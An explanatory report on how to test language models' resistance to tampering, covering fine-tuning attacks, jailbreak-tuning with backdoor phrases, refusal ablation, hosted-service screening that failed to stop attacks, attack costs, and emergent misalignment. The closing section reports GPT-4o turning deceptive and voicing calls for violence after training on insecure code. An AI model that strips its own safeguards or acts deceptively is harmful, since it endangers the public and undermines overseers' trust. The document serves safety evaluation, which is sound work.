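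The limit also misses any damage the developer does to the model by adding a defence before the attack. Hossain and colleagues tested a released version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated tampering. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss was due to formatting, because 22% of its answers lacked the letter that the automatic marking needed, but marking by a language model raised the score only to 24%. A 10% limit measured from 18% ignores this earlier loss, so testers should also compare the defended model's ability with the original model's.

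### When one test can stand in for another

Hossain and colleagues use one safety test and one ability test because running every test on 40 configurations is expensive. To see how much information this loses, they compared how different scores changed after tampering, across 48 pairings of model and attack. The rank correlation with the change in StrongREJECT was 0.71 for JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, and 0.66 for SafetyGap, which covers help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It was lowest for Policy-Eval, the scoring method from the 2023 experiment, at 0.54, with a rough 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.7 because there were only 48 pairings. These figures support using StrongREJECT to rank attacks roughly, but not to predict the result of another test.

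The ability tests seem to agree better. MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% in 28 pairings, and in 79–89% of those, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% too. But the utility bound keeps configurations in which MMLU-Pro scores did not fall much, and the 79–89% figure does not measure how often other abilities collapsed in those. Running a second ability test on the winning configuration would be an easy precaution. For biology it is close to essential, because scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not track MMLU-Pro scores at all.

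Attacks that removed more safeguards tended to reduce ability more, but the correlation between changes in MMLU-Pro and changes in StrongREJECT was only −0.39, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

### Controls and the margin of error

A model's harm score after an attack needs to be compared with the untouched model's score, measured with the same requests, system prompt, judge and number of replies. In TamperBench, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after its most harmful tampering, but it had already scored 0.64 before.

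The next control is a copy of the model fine-tuned only on harmless data, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) suspect that most well-meaning developers do not know this. Without the control, a tester cannot tell how much of the damage came from the harmful content. Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 examples and searched the same range of settings for both kinds of fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score averaged 0.35 over the harmless runs and 0.85 over the malicious attacks.

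Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's added matrices. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a tester can repeat a run exactly or change only the random choices. Fraser and colleagues ask whether safety scores can be reproduced across seeds and lengths of training, which must be settled before anyone can say that a defence helps. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT master's thesis on attacks against TAR, found that the same attack could succeed from some starting points and fail from others, so a developer who ran it once and saw it fail might wrongly conclude that the defence worked.

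How to report results from different random seeds depends on the purpose. The most harmful result matters when estimating the danger from someone who holds the weights. The average and spread are more informative for comparing how well two models resist attack, provided each model gets the same number of attempts. In both cases, it is sensible to rerun the most successful attack configuration with new seeds and new requests, because the best of 40 results is partly due to luck.

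A small set of requests gives an imprecise score. Souly and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the average over 313 requests has a margin of error of 1.64 × √(0.25 / 313) = 0.046 at 90% confidence. For a single category with 50 requests, the same formula gives 0.12, so most differences between categories are too small to interpret. Replies to the same request resemble one another, so sending each of 50 requests ten times does not produce 500 independent results. The confidence interval should be calculated from the variation between requests. If a tester finds no harmful replies to 100 requests, the true rate could still be about 3%.

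### Following the model through training

Comparing a model before and after an attack does not show how long its safeguards lasted. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) gives the example of one model that stays safe for 400 training steps and another that fails at step 50. Both may end in the same state, but the first took far more training to break.

Dahlgren and Muhamed test the model before training and then every 100 steps up to step 500. At each step *t* they multiply two numbers to get a tamper resistance score (TRS), and the tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under its curve:

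TRS(*t*) = Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*)

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(*t*) d*t*

Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. Safety is the error rate on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, so it measures whether the model knows the material, not whether it refuses. TRI multiplies the two at each step, so a model can't score well by being safe at one step and capable at another. The published TRI values are all below 0.4, which implies that Dahlgren and Muhamed averaged the product over the steps instead of reporting the raw area under the curve.

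A before-and-after test would give the same result for two models whose TRS falls from 0.35 to 0.10, even if one stays at 0.35 until step 400 and the other drops to 0.10 by step 100. Joining the measurements with straight lines gives average scores of 0.325 for the first model and 0.125 for the second.

The intermediate measurements also showed that some models temporarily recovered during training instead of declining steadily, so a test run only at the end could give an unusually good or bad result. An attacker would presumably save copies during training and keep the best one. The TRI does not measure how harmful that copy is, so it can supplement a worst-case score but not replace it.

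Checking every 100 steps is also too infrequent for attacks on refusal. In the 2023 experiment, five weight updates undid much of Llama-2's safety training, and TamperTest's next check would have come at step 100. The method could still work well with more frequent checks at the start and a refusal test instead of WMDP-bio.

The TRI also mixes tamper resistance with the model's original knowledge. A model with little knowledge of biology gets a high safety score without any safeguard. A model that fails to give readable answers can also score high, as TAR probably did. Its average safety was 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of WMDP-bio questions correctly, while random guessing among the four options would get 25%. Multiplying safety by capability kept TAR from ranking first. Its capability averaged only 0.144, and it came last of 11 models, with a TRI that the paper gives as 0.145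 in one place and 0.161 in another.

Small differences in the TRI mean little because each test had only 100 questions. Changing the number of examples per update moved the TRI of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 0.022. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that a Llama 3 model with a different defence, latent adversarial training, outperformed this undefended model, but the gap was only 0.005.

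## Testing a model whose weights can be downloaded

A test of an open-weight model must imitate someone who holds the weights, has plenty of time and faces no oversight. There is no standard way to do this. Casper and colleagues note that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models do not cover tampering. As far as they know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only one whose developer has reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release.

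The most thorough public example is TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Sixteen were ordinary Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral models, and five were published variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, and they tried 40 training configurations of each per model, or 6,720 runs in all. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack while staying within the 10% utility bound.

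### The untouched model

The tester first records the unmodified model's scores for harm and general ability, since every later result is measured against them. These scores can mislead unless the tester also reads the replies. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from each of several models. The smallest Llama-3 base model answered none of the ten requests and mostly continued the text as if it were the start of a document. The base version of Mistral-7B had a low StrongREJECT score of 0.31, but it refused only one of its ten requests and wrote nonsense in reply to four. After a LoRA attack, it answered nine of the ten directly. Ten replies are far too few to estimate a rate, but enough to show that a low score came from incompetence rather than a safeguard.

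### A range of attacks

The tester then chooses attacks that work in different ways. The table lists the nine in TamperBench and gives the average score across the 21 models for the six that train the model on harmful data. Three of the attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to every harmful example so that the model learns to comply with requests that contain it.

| Attack | What it involves | Average StrongREJECT score |
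|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Harmful examples worded so that being helpful conflicts with being safe | 0.84 |
| Harmful full fine-tuning | Harmful examples, with every weight free to change | 0.82 |
| Harmful LoRA | The same examples, with only small added matrices trained | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Harmful examples that all contain a fixed phrase | 0.79 |
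| Multilingual fine-tuning | The harmful examples translated into French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | Harmful examples with added wording about the style of the answer | 0.76 |
| Embedding attack | No change to the weights; the attacker calculates numbers to feed in with the prompt | Fairly mild effect on models with 7–8 billion weights |
| Harmless full fine-tuning | Text from books, with every weight free to change | Below the harmful attacks |
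| Harmless LoRA | The same text, with only small added matrices trained | Below the harmful attacks |

Other researchers devised the jailbreak-tuning attacks, which originally hid a small share of harmful data among harmless examples. Hossain and colleagues used only harmful data, because nobody screens the data when an attacker fine-tunes downloaded weights.

The top three averages are too close to rank with much confidence, though the competing-objectives attack produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only that attack would have understated the worst case for the other seven. StrongREJECT's requests are in English, so the French result shows that the damage spread well beyond the language of the training data.

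### The search over settings

Each fine-tuning attack requires a search over training settings, because the same data can do little damage with some settings and a great deal with others. TamperBench varied settings such as how far each update moved the weights, how long training lasted and how the requests were formatted. It used the results of earlier runs to choose the settings for later ones.

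Without a proper search for strong attacks, a tester can easily conclude that a model is robust when the attack was just weak. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence for Qwen3-8B against a deliberately weakened attack that used a short training run and little harmful data. The defended model scored 0.07 against that attack, which on its own would have made the defence look successful, but at least 0.82 against the full-strength version.

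Forty runs per attack is a serious effort, but it probably did not find the true worst case. The search aimed only for the highest StrongREJECT score, and the researchers applied the utility bound afterwards. Some of the 40 runs therefore went on settings that wrecked the model, and a search that pursued harm and ability together might have found something worse within the bound. The training data was also fixed. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, going from 64 harmful examples to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7, while letting the search use two more training algorithms made no difference. The published scores are best read as the worst that these researchers found with this data. (The embedding attack had no search at all, because one run cost seven or eight times as much as a fine-tuning run.)

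### Discarding damaged models

The tester next discards every run that exceeds the limit on utility loss. The choice of limit affects some models more than others. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss instead of 10%, harmfulness rose further, with especially large jumps for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Readers can't see this difference if the tester reports results at only one limit.

Ability needs to be measured directly, because simpler checks can miss large losses. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, removed refusal from ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and kept only edits that barely changed the probabilities for the first token of replies to harmless requests. One edit that met this limit still lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores on five ability tests by an average of 21.4 percentage points, including a drop of 53 points on a coding test.

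### Worst case and average

After excluding the damaged models, testers take the highest remaining score for each attack. The worst case is the highest of these scores across all the attacks, and it matters most for release because an attacker needs only one method that works. The average across the malicious attacks indicates roughly how much searching an attacker might have to do. It is not a probability of success, since a competent attacker does not choose methods at random.

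Qwen3-4B shows why a report needs both the average and the worst case. After post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot, its average was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base version. The worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. An attacker who found the best method would therefore do almost as well against the post-trained model, which a reader shown only the averages might not realize. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored similarly on both measures, with averages of 0.82–0.85 and worst cases of 0.86–0.90.

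Post-trained models in the Qwen3 family also generally scored lower after tampering than their base versions. In the Llama-3 family, post-trained models scored higher than their base versions, by a large margin for the smallest model and only slightly for the models with 3 and 8 billion weights.

The components of the StrongREJECT score help explain this. After malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of requests, against 9% for the base model, and its answers were somewhat less specific and convincing. The two 8-billion-weight Qwen3 models refused almost equally often, so the post-trained model's advantage came mainly from giving worse answers. The 8-billion-weight Llamas also refused equally often, but the post-trained one gave slightly better answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest that training Llama to follow instructions made it better at following harmful ones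 too, once it no longer refused them.

Two model families are too few to show which effect is more common, and the details of Qwen's safety training are unknown. A developer therefore cannot assume that post-training has made a model more resistant. If it publishes both the base and post-trained versions, it should test both, because an attacker can start from whichever works better.

### Damage from harmless data

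The two attacks that used harmless data also raised harmfulness, with very little loss of ability. Accidental damage of this kind is hard to spot, because a company that checks only whether its product still works after fine-tuning will see no problem.

The average of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after harmless fine-tuning is higher than a typical company should expect from the same data, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result here too. No honest developer picks training settings that way, so the figure is closer to the upper end of the accidental damage that text could cause. But the text consisted of passages from books, which are unlike the question-and-answer data that many companies use, and other data could do more harm. A company worried about accidents should fine-tune the model on its own data several times with its usual settings, and report the typical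 score as well as the highest.

Results for accidental damage should also stay separate from those for attacks. One defended version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, better than the undefended model's 0.35, but both averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks. If all nine attacks were averaged together, the defense would appear to give some protection against an attacker, when it gave essentially none.

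### Larger models

Most of these results come from models that are small by current standards, and larger models might be harder to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues began to check this, with 30 runs per attack.

| Attack | Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 |
| Harmful LoRA | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 |
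| Competing objectives | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | Qwen3-8B | 0.89 |

These results show no sign that size protects a model. The harmful LoRA runs on the larger models used only 64 examples, compared with 1,350 in the main experiment. A higher score may also reflect better answers more than weaker safeguards, as it does among the smaller models. But three results on two models are weak evidence, and both models are smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

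### Refusal ablation needs no harmful training data

All of TamperBench's attacks on the weights are forms of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues observe that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, and they ask whether the difficulty of getting harmful training data might hold some attackers back. It would not hold back an attacker who uses refusal ablation, because that method needs no harmful answers. According to Young, a few hundred harmful and harmless requests and a single graphics processor are enough.

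A defence against fine-tuning may do little against ablation. Young cites an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B in which the attacker tried 96 versions of a simple ablation edit and kept the best. The best version succeeded on 99% of requests when the model had no defence, and on 79–98% when it had defences designed to resist fine-tuning. A developer that tested only fine-tuning would have missed this weakness.

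Ablation also comes in several forms, and a tester who tries only one can reach the wrong conclusion. Young applied at least four methods to each of ten models and had an automatic judge count refusals on 972 harmful requests that were not used to choose the edits. Three of the methods remove one or more refusal directions. The fourth optimises the weights directly, without finding a direction, so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests that the four newer, larger models refused.

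| Model | Before editing | After removing refusal directions (range over three methods) | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0–74.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 40.4–90.1% | 0.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 41.7–68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0–28.5% | 4.2% |

Gemma-4-31B would have passed a test that used only the weakest of these methods, but failed completely against another. The choice of method also changed which Olmo model looked more resistant. After one direction-based method, the older model refused 3.6% of requests and the newer one 65.0%, which on its own would suggest great progress in safety training. After the optimised edit, the older model refused 13.3% and the newer one 10.8%.

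These numbers are also rather uncertain. Young ran each search only once for the larger models. In a repeat on two smaller ones, changing only the random seed in most cases, the refusal rate moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. Nobody has checked the judge against human readers on edited models. Stronger edits were also available. Young compared eight altered models published by other people with the study's best edits to the same originals, and four of the eight refused less. A public altered version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best, and its average ability had changed by less than one point. Developers therefore have good reason to include published altered versions of their earlier models in any test, since these show what outsiders can already do.

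The utility bound matters for ablation as it does for fine-tuning. Across the 42 main edits in the 2026 study, changes in average ability ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found a wider range on grade-school mathematics, from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. That loss was more than a quarter of the original score, enough to break a 10% bound on that test. An attack can also fail because of the attacker's software rather than the model's resistance. In Young's comparison, one program ran on all 16 models, but another ran on only five because it did not support the designs of the rest.

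Tests built around fine-tuning miss more than refusal ablation. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging (combining the weights of several models) and quantisation (storing each weight less precisely to save memory). People make all of these changes for ordinary reasons. Researchers have not yet tried them as deliberate attacks on models designed to resist tampering, so a developer who wants to test for them has little research to guide them.

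### Altered models in use

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety company, tried removing a model's safeguards with free software. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of the *Financial Times* report, says that altering Meta's Llama 3.3 took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also gave harmful answers. The test is good evidence that the attack has become easy, since journalists carried it out, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the altered models were. The report describes individual answers, without scoring the models on a fixed set of requests or measuring whether they lost any ability.

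Many altered models are also available ready-made. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from the same month, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face labelled as having their refusals ablated, up from about 600 in 2024. It also reported that NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, had found that these models now outnumber those altered in other ways. A test without ablation therefore omits the most common form of deliberate tampering on the site.

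*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 altered models, in which the most active 5% of producers had made 60% of the models. On average the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model labeled as never refusing may still refuse some requests. The developer of the software that the *Financial Times* used told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. These are the developer's own figures, and the number of downloads doesn't measure the number of users.

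It is much harder to find out what people do with these models, because they run on private machines. WXXI News describes a supporter of the Islamic State group who claimed to have used one to research explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. It also mentions uses in security research and in law enforcement, where officers can simulate a possible terrorist attack. These anecdotes don't show how common harmful use is compared with legitimate use.

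### Compliance and dangerous ability

Young's results show that a model can comply with a request without giving harmful help. The first judge identified which replies from the edited larger models were refusals, and a second judge rated 75.1% of the rest harmful. About two thirds of the non-refusing replies across all the main edits hit the length limit, so the judges often saw only the start of an answer.

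Other experiments that Young cites compare compliance with skill. In one, removing a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited coding models complied with requests to put vulnerabilities into software, but their success rate depended on model size.

TamperBench's figure of 0.74 also comes from fairly easy requests. It does not show that any of the 21 models could help an expert build a weapon, and most are probably too weak to help much with that.

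The same result is much more worrying for a more capable model. If anyone can remove the refusals in minutes, the developer has to justify releasing the weights by what the model can do without refusals. Meta appears to take a similar view. It declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, but a person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta assesses the abilities of its open models before release, and does not release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Google called ablation "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that its own models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch.

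Testing a model as released may not show how dangerous it could become. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on a few examples and giving it more steps to reason can raise its performance well above what its developer measured under default conditions. An attacker who has the weights can do both. To measure the potential danger, the developer has to train the model for the dangerous task and then test it.

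## Testing hosted fine-tuning services and comparing them with open weights

A tester who has downloaded a model's weights can watch every stage of an attack. On a hosted service, most of the experiment runs on the provider's machines, so the tester sees only whether the service accepts an upload, whether the training job finishes, and what the finished model replies.

The tester also needs the provider's permission, since the uploads look exactly like a real attack. If the provider exempts the tester's account from data screening, the results show how the model responds to harmful training, but not what an ordinary customer could get through. Without an exemption, the test covers the whole service, but the tester may never get a finished model to examine. Ideally the provider allows some jobs with the exemption and some without. They should also agree beforehand on who may query the tuned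 models and when the provider will delete them.

### Two results to report

| What the tester sees | What it shows about the service | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| The service refuses the upload | Screening stopped this dataset | Nothing |
| The job stops, or the provider withholds the tuned model | A later check stopped it, unless the job simply failed | Nothing |
| The tuned model refuses harmful requests | The job got through | It resisted this training, or a filter blocked its replies |
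| The tuned model complies with harmful requests | The job got through | The training weakened its safeguards, provided the untouched model refused the same requests |

The tester should therefore report how many jobs the provider accepted separately from how harmful the resulting models were, because very different services can have the same combined average. Suppose a tester submits ten attack jobs, the provider refuses eight, and the two finished models each have a StrongREJECT score of 0.80. If the refused jobs count as zeros, the average is 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16. A service that accepted all ten jobs and produced ten fairly safe models could have the same average.

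The first service poses a much greater risk if an attacker is persistent. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of succeeding, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of obtaining at least one model scoring 0.80. Real attempts are not independent, because the provider may close the account after a few refusals and the attacker may learn from them. But the example shows why a refused job should count as missing data in the harm score, not as a zero.

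A low harm score for accepted jobs could reflect mild training data more than a resistant model. Screening tends to remove the most openly harmful datasets, so the jobs that pass may use milder data than an attacker with the weights would.

The tester needs the same controls as in a test of open weights, and should score the untuned model through the same interface as the tuned ones. If the attack adds particular wording to the training examples, the tester should query each model with and without that wording. This includes the untuned model, because the wording may jailbreak it without any training.

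### The main comparison

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group in Berkeley, is the broadest published comparison. The researchers attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune at the time, along with two small open-weight models.

| Where training ran | Models | Data screening | Reported effect on general ability |
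|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | GPT-4.1 mini lost some; the others stayed about the same |
| Google's Vertex AI | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | None reported |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | None reported |
| The researchers' own hardware | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | No | None reported |

The study also ran a few attacks on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but testing these models in full was too expensive. The main experiments mixed 100 harmful examples into a larger harmless dataset and made three passes through the data. Screening at OpenAI and Amazon did not prevent the attacks.

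The researchers scored each model on 60 StrongREJECT requests in six categories, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Souly and colleagues' worst-case formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.11 at 90% confidence for 60 requests, and about ±0.26 for a single category, which has ten requests on average. The sample is therefore large enough to show that an attack removed most of a model's safeguards, but too small to reliably rank two models that score 0.82 and 0.88 or identify the categories in which a model's safeguards work best.

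Murphy and colleagues compared training on plain harmful examples with jailbreak-tuning, which trains and prompts a model with the same jailbreak wording and was later adopted by TamperBench. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training, they also tested untuned models and models trained on plain harmful data, each with and without jailbreak wording. Jailbreak-tuning did more damage than either the prompt or the training alone. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, which sets helpfulness against safety, scored 0.8 or more and had the highest score for nearly every hosted model. A set of strong jailbreak prompts used without training scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others.

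Training GPT-4o on plain harmful data gave a score of about 0.35, while adding a harmless-looking instruction about style to every example raised the score to 0.7 or more. Testing with only the plain data would have made GPT-4o seem considerably safer than it was.

The supplementary results on GPT-4 show the same thing at a lower poisoning rate. These are the figures after three passes through a dataset in which 0.5% of the examples were harmful:

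| Attack on GPT-4 | Requests refused | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful data | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| Backdoor | 67.9% | 0.22 |
| Competing objectives | 52.1% | 0.36 |
| Style modulation | 39.2% | 0.46 |

On GPT-4, the style attack did better than competing objectives and stayed ahead after four and five passes. Murphy and colleagues tried only one version of each attack there, so the difference may come from the particular wording they used. The result is still a good reason to run several attacks on any new model, even when one has won most earlier comparisons. GPT-4 models trained with jailbreak wording also behaved much more safely when requests omitted that wording, so a check that used only ordinary requests would have missed most of the damage.

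Some of the Claude results are missing because Amazon's service blocked the fine-tuning jobs. Claude 3 Haiku also scored near the maximum once a job got through, so it would be a mistake to read the gaps on a chart as resistance.

The researchers measured general ability with 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. After jailbreak-tuning, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 scored about as well as the untuned models. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every kind of fine-tuning, so the loss was not specific to jailbreak-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that MMLU measures ordinary academic knowledge and that StrongREJECT does not check whether harmful answers are correct or complete. Their data and tests consisted of harmful questions and answers, so the results may not apply to models that carry out tasks with software tools.

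The experiments on Llama and Qwen tested how harm changed with the poisoning rate (between 10 and 100 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000), the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Increasing any of these generally increased harm. At the extremes, all the attacks had similar results, either because none had much effect or because all had reached the top of the scale. In between, competing-objectives training was the most harmful, and backdoors were not consistently more harmful than plain harmful data. Training on the harmless data alone had a limited effect.

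The results are strong evidence that hosting did not protect these commercial models, but much weaker evidence about whether commercial models resist training better than open ones, because both open models had only 8 billion weights and went through a different set of experiments. The study is consistent with the view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards are easier to remove from open weights, since a hosted customer still has to deal with a provider's checks. However, the final scores suggest that this extra difficulty gave little protection in 2025.

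### What screening bought on Gemini

Because Google did not screen the training data, Murphy and colleagues could train the same Gemini models on data that was 2% harmful, as in the main experiments, and on data that was entirely harmful. The difference in results gives a rough estimate of what Google would gain from screening that limited attackers to 2%.

| Model | Fall in StrongREJECT score when the harmful share drops from 100% to 2% |
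|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | About 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | About 0.1–0.2 |

The gain would have been large for the older model and modest for the newer one. Murphy and colleagues think Gemini 2.0 Flash learned the attacks more easily and already scored close to the maximum with little harmful data. They suggest providers may need stricter screening for models that are easier to corrupt. A provider would then have to test each new model before deciding how much harmful data its screening can let through.

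This assumes that the filter would reduce the harmful share without stopping the job, and that the attacker would not respond by improving the remaining examples, so it does not estimate how well any real filter works. If the dataset stays the same size, raising the harmful share from 2% to 100% also multiplies the number of harmful examples by fifty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number. The gain also depended on the type of attack, particularly for the older model.

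Still, two Gemini models are enough to show that a screening system can add a lot of protection to one model and little to its successor.

### What an attack costs

A hosted job in the FAR.AI study cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. A job on one of the small open-weight models took an average of 15 minutes on H100s, Nvidia processors that companies rent out by the hour. Murphy and colleagues do not give the number of processors per job, so the cost of an open-weight job depends on the number of GPUs as well as the rental price:

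cost = 0.25 hours × number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour

At an illustrative price of $4 per GPU-hour, the job would cost $1 on one GPU or $8 on eight. Renting would stay cheaper than the $50 hosted job until the price reached $200 an hour for one GPU, or $25 per GPU-hour for eight.

The open-weight models had 8 billion weights, and larger ones need more memory and computing time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers used LoRA to remove the safety training from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. The paper says that removing safeguards is "far cheaper" when the weights are public, which is true of the small models here but not obviously true in general. In the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Refusal ablation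 of a 70-billion-weight model costs less than $5, but customers of hosted services cannot use it.

Repeated attempts widen the gap. A search over 40 configurations, as in TamperBench, would cost about $2,000 at $50 a job. Run one after another, the jobs would take 60–160 hours at 1.5–4 hours each, compared with ten hours at 15 minutes each. The provider of the hosted service could also detect the attack during any of the 40 jobs.

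Both prices leave out some important costs:

- collecting harmful examples and preparing the dataset
- failed runs and refused uploads
- generating and judging the test replies
- the time of someone who knows how to run the training
- running the finished model, which a hosted customer pays for by use and a weight holder has to find hardware for
- for the hosted attacker, the risk of losing the account or being identified

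An attack need not take much skilled labour. FAR.AI's researchers say that their attack on GPT-4.1 took ten minutes of engineering time and less than an hour in total, though someone without their working data and methods would take longer. Attackers can also reduce the labour by using open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

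Authorised testers could also save money by trying many jailbreaks as prompts, then paying to fine-tune on only a few that work best. In the FAR.AI study, jailbreaks that worked better as prompts on untuned models also tended to do more damage in fine-tuning, though this correlation is based on rather few data points. The style and backdoor attacks do not work as prompts alone, so testers should include some of those regardless.

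### DeepSeek R1 beside closed models

FAR.AI had published a smaller comparison in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length before answering. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained to imitate R1. They tested the full R1, which has 671 billion weights, only with jailbreak prompts, so the results do not show how fine-tuning would affect it.

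Before fine-tuning, the models refused nearly every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. After fine-tuning, every model scored above 80% and refused few requests. The models did not consistently refuse any kind of request. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, they answered even the most often refused request seven times.

The similar final scores do not mean that the four models were equally easy to corrupt, because the training data differed:

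| Model | Harmful examples | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1,500 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5,000 | 100% |

Gemini received 50 times as many harmful examples as GPT-4o. If all four models end up near the top of the scale, the one that needed the fewest harmful examples could be the most vulnerable, but this design cannot show that. GPT-4o and Claude also received different harmless data. To compare resistance, the researchers would need to have trained every model on the same data and measured how harm increased with the number of harmful examples.

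The test also showed why someone has to read the replies. One version of the R1 attack looked like the best of all, scoring above 93% with only 1.7% of requests refused. But when Murphy and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the model had stopped reasoning altogether and that its answers were much worse. They instead reported a lower-scoring version, after checking that it typically gave detailed answers. A utility bound based only on short factual questions might miss this kind of loss in a reasoning model.

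In the prompt tests, R1 seemed somewhat easier to jailbreak than the closed models, especially on fraud, vandalism and cybercrime. The closed models' providers also had the advantage of being able to filter replies, though they apparently weren't doing so. The team judged that a simple filter would have stopped its attacks on those models, but expected more sophisticated attacks to get round it.

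### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that a test of refusals barely detects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training only to write insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers encouraged violence or called for the eradication of humanity. This effect, which they named emergent misalignment, differs from an ordinary fine-tuning attack because the model produces harmful views that nobody asked for and that did not appear in the training data.

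Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect again in GPT-4o. They compared a copy trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, which controls for the damage that any coding data might do. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Test of GPT-4o | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of StrongREJECT requests | 99.0% | 98.1% |
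| Original 48 questions about the model's views | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| New set of 240 unfinished sentences | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception test | 50.0% | 26.9% |

A tester who looked only at the first row would conclude that the insecure code did almost no harm. A test of a hosted service therefore needs to measure honesty and unprompted behaviour as well as responses to harmful requests, particularly when the customer's data is narrow and technical.

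The measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions asked. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley's team found a rate of 20% on eight questions it had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on the 48 it had chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate.

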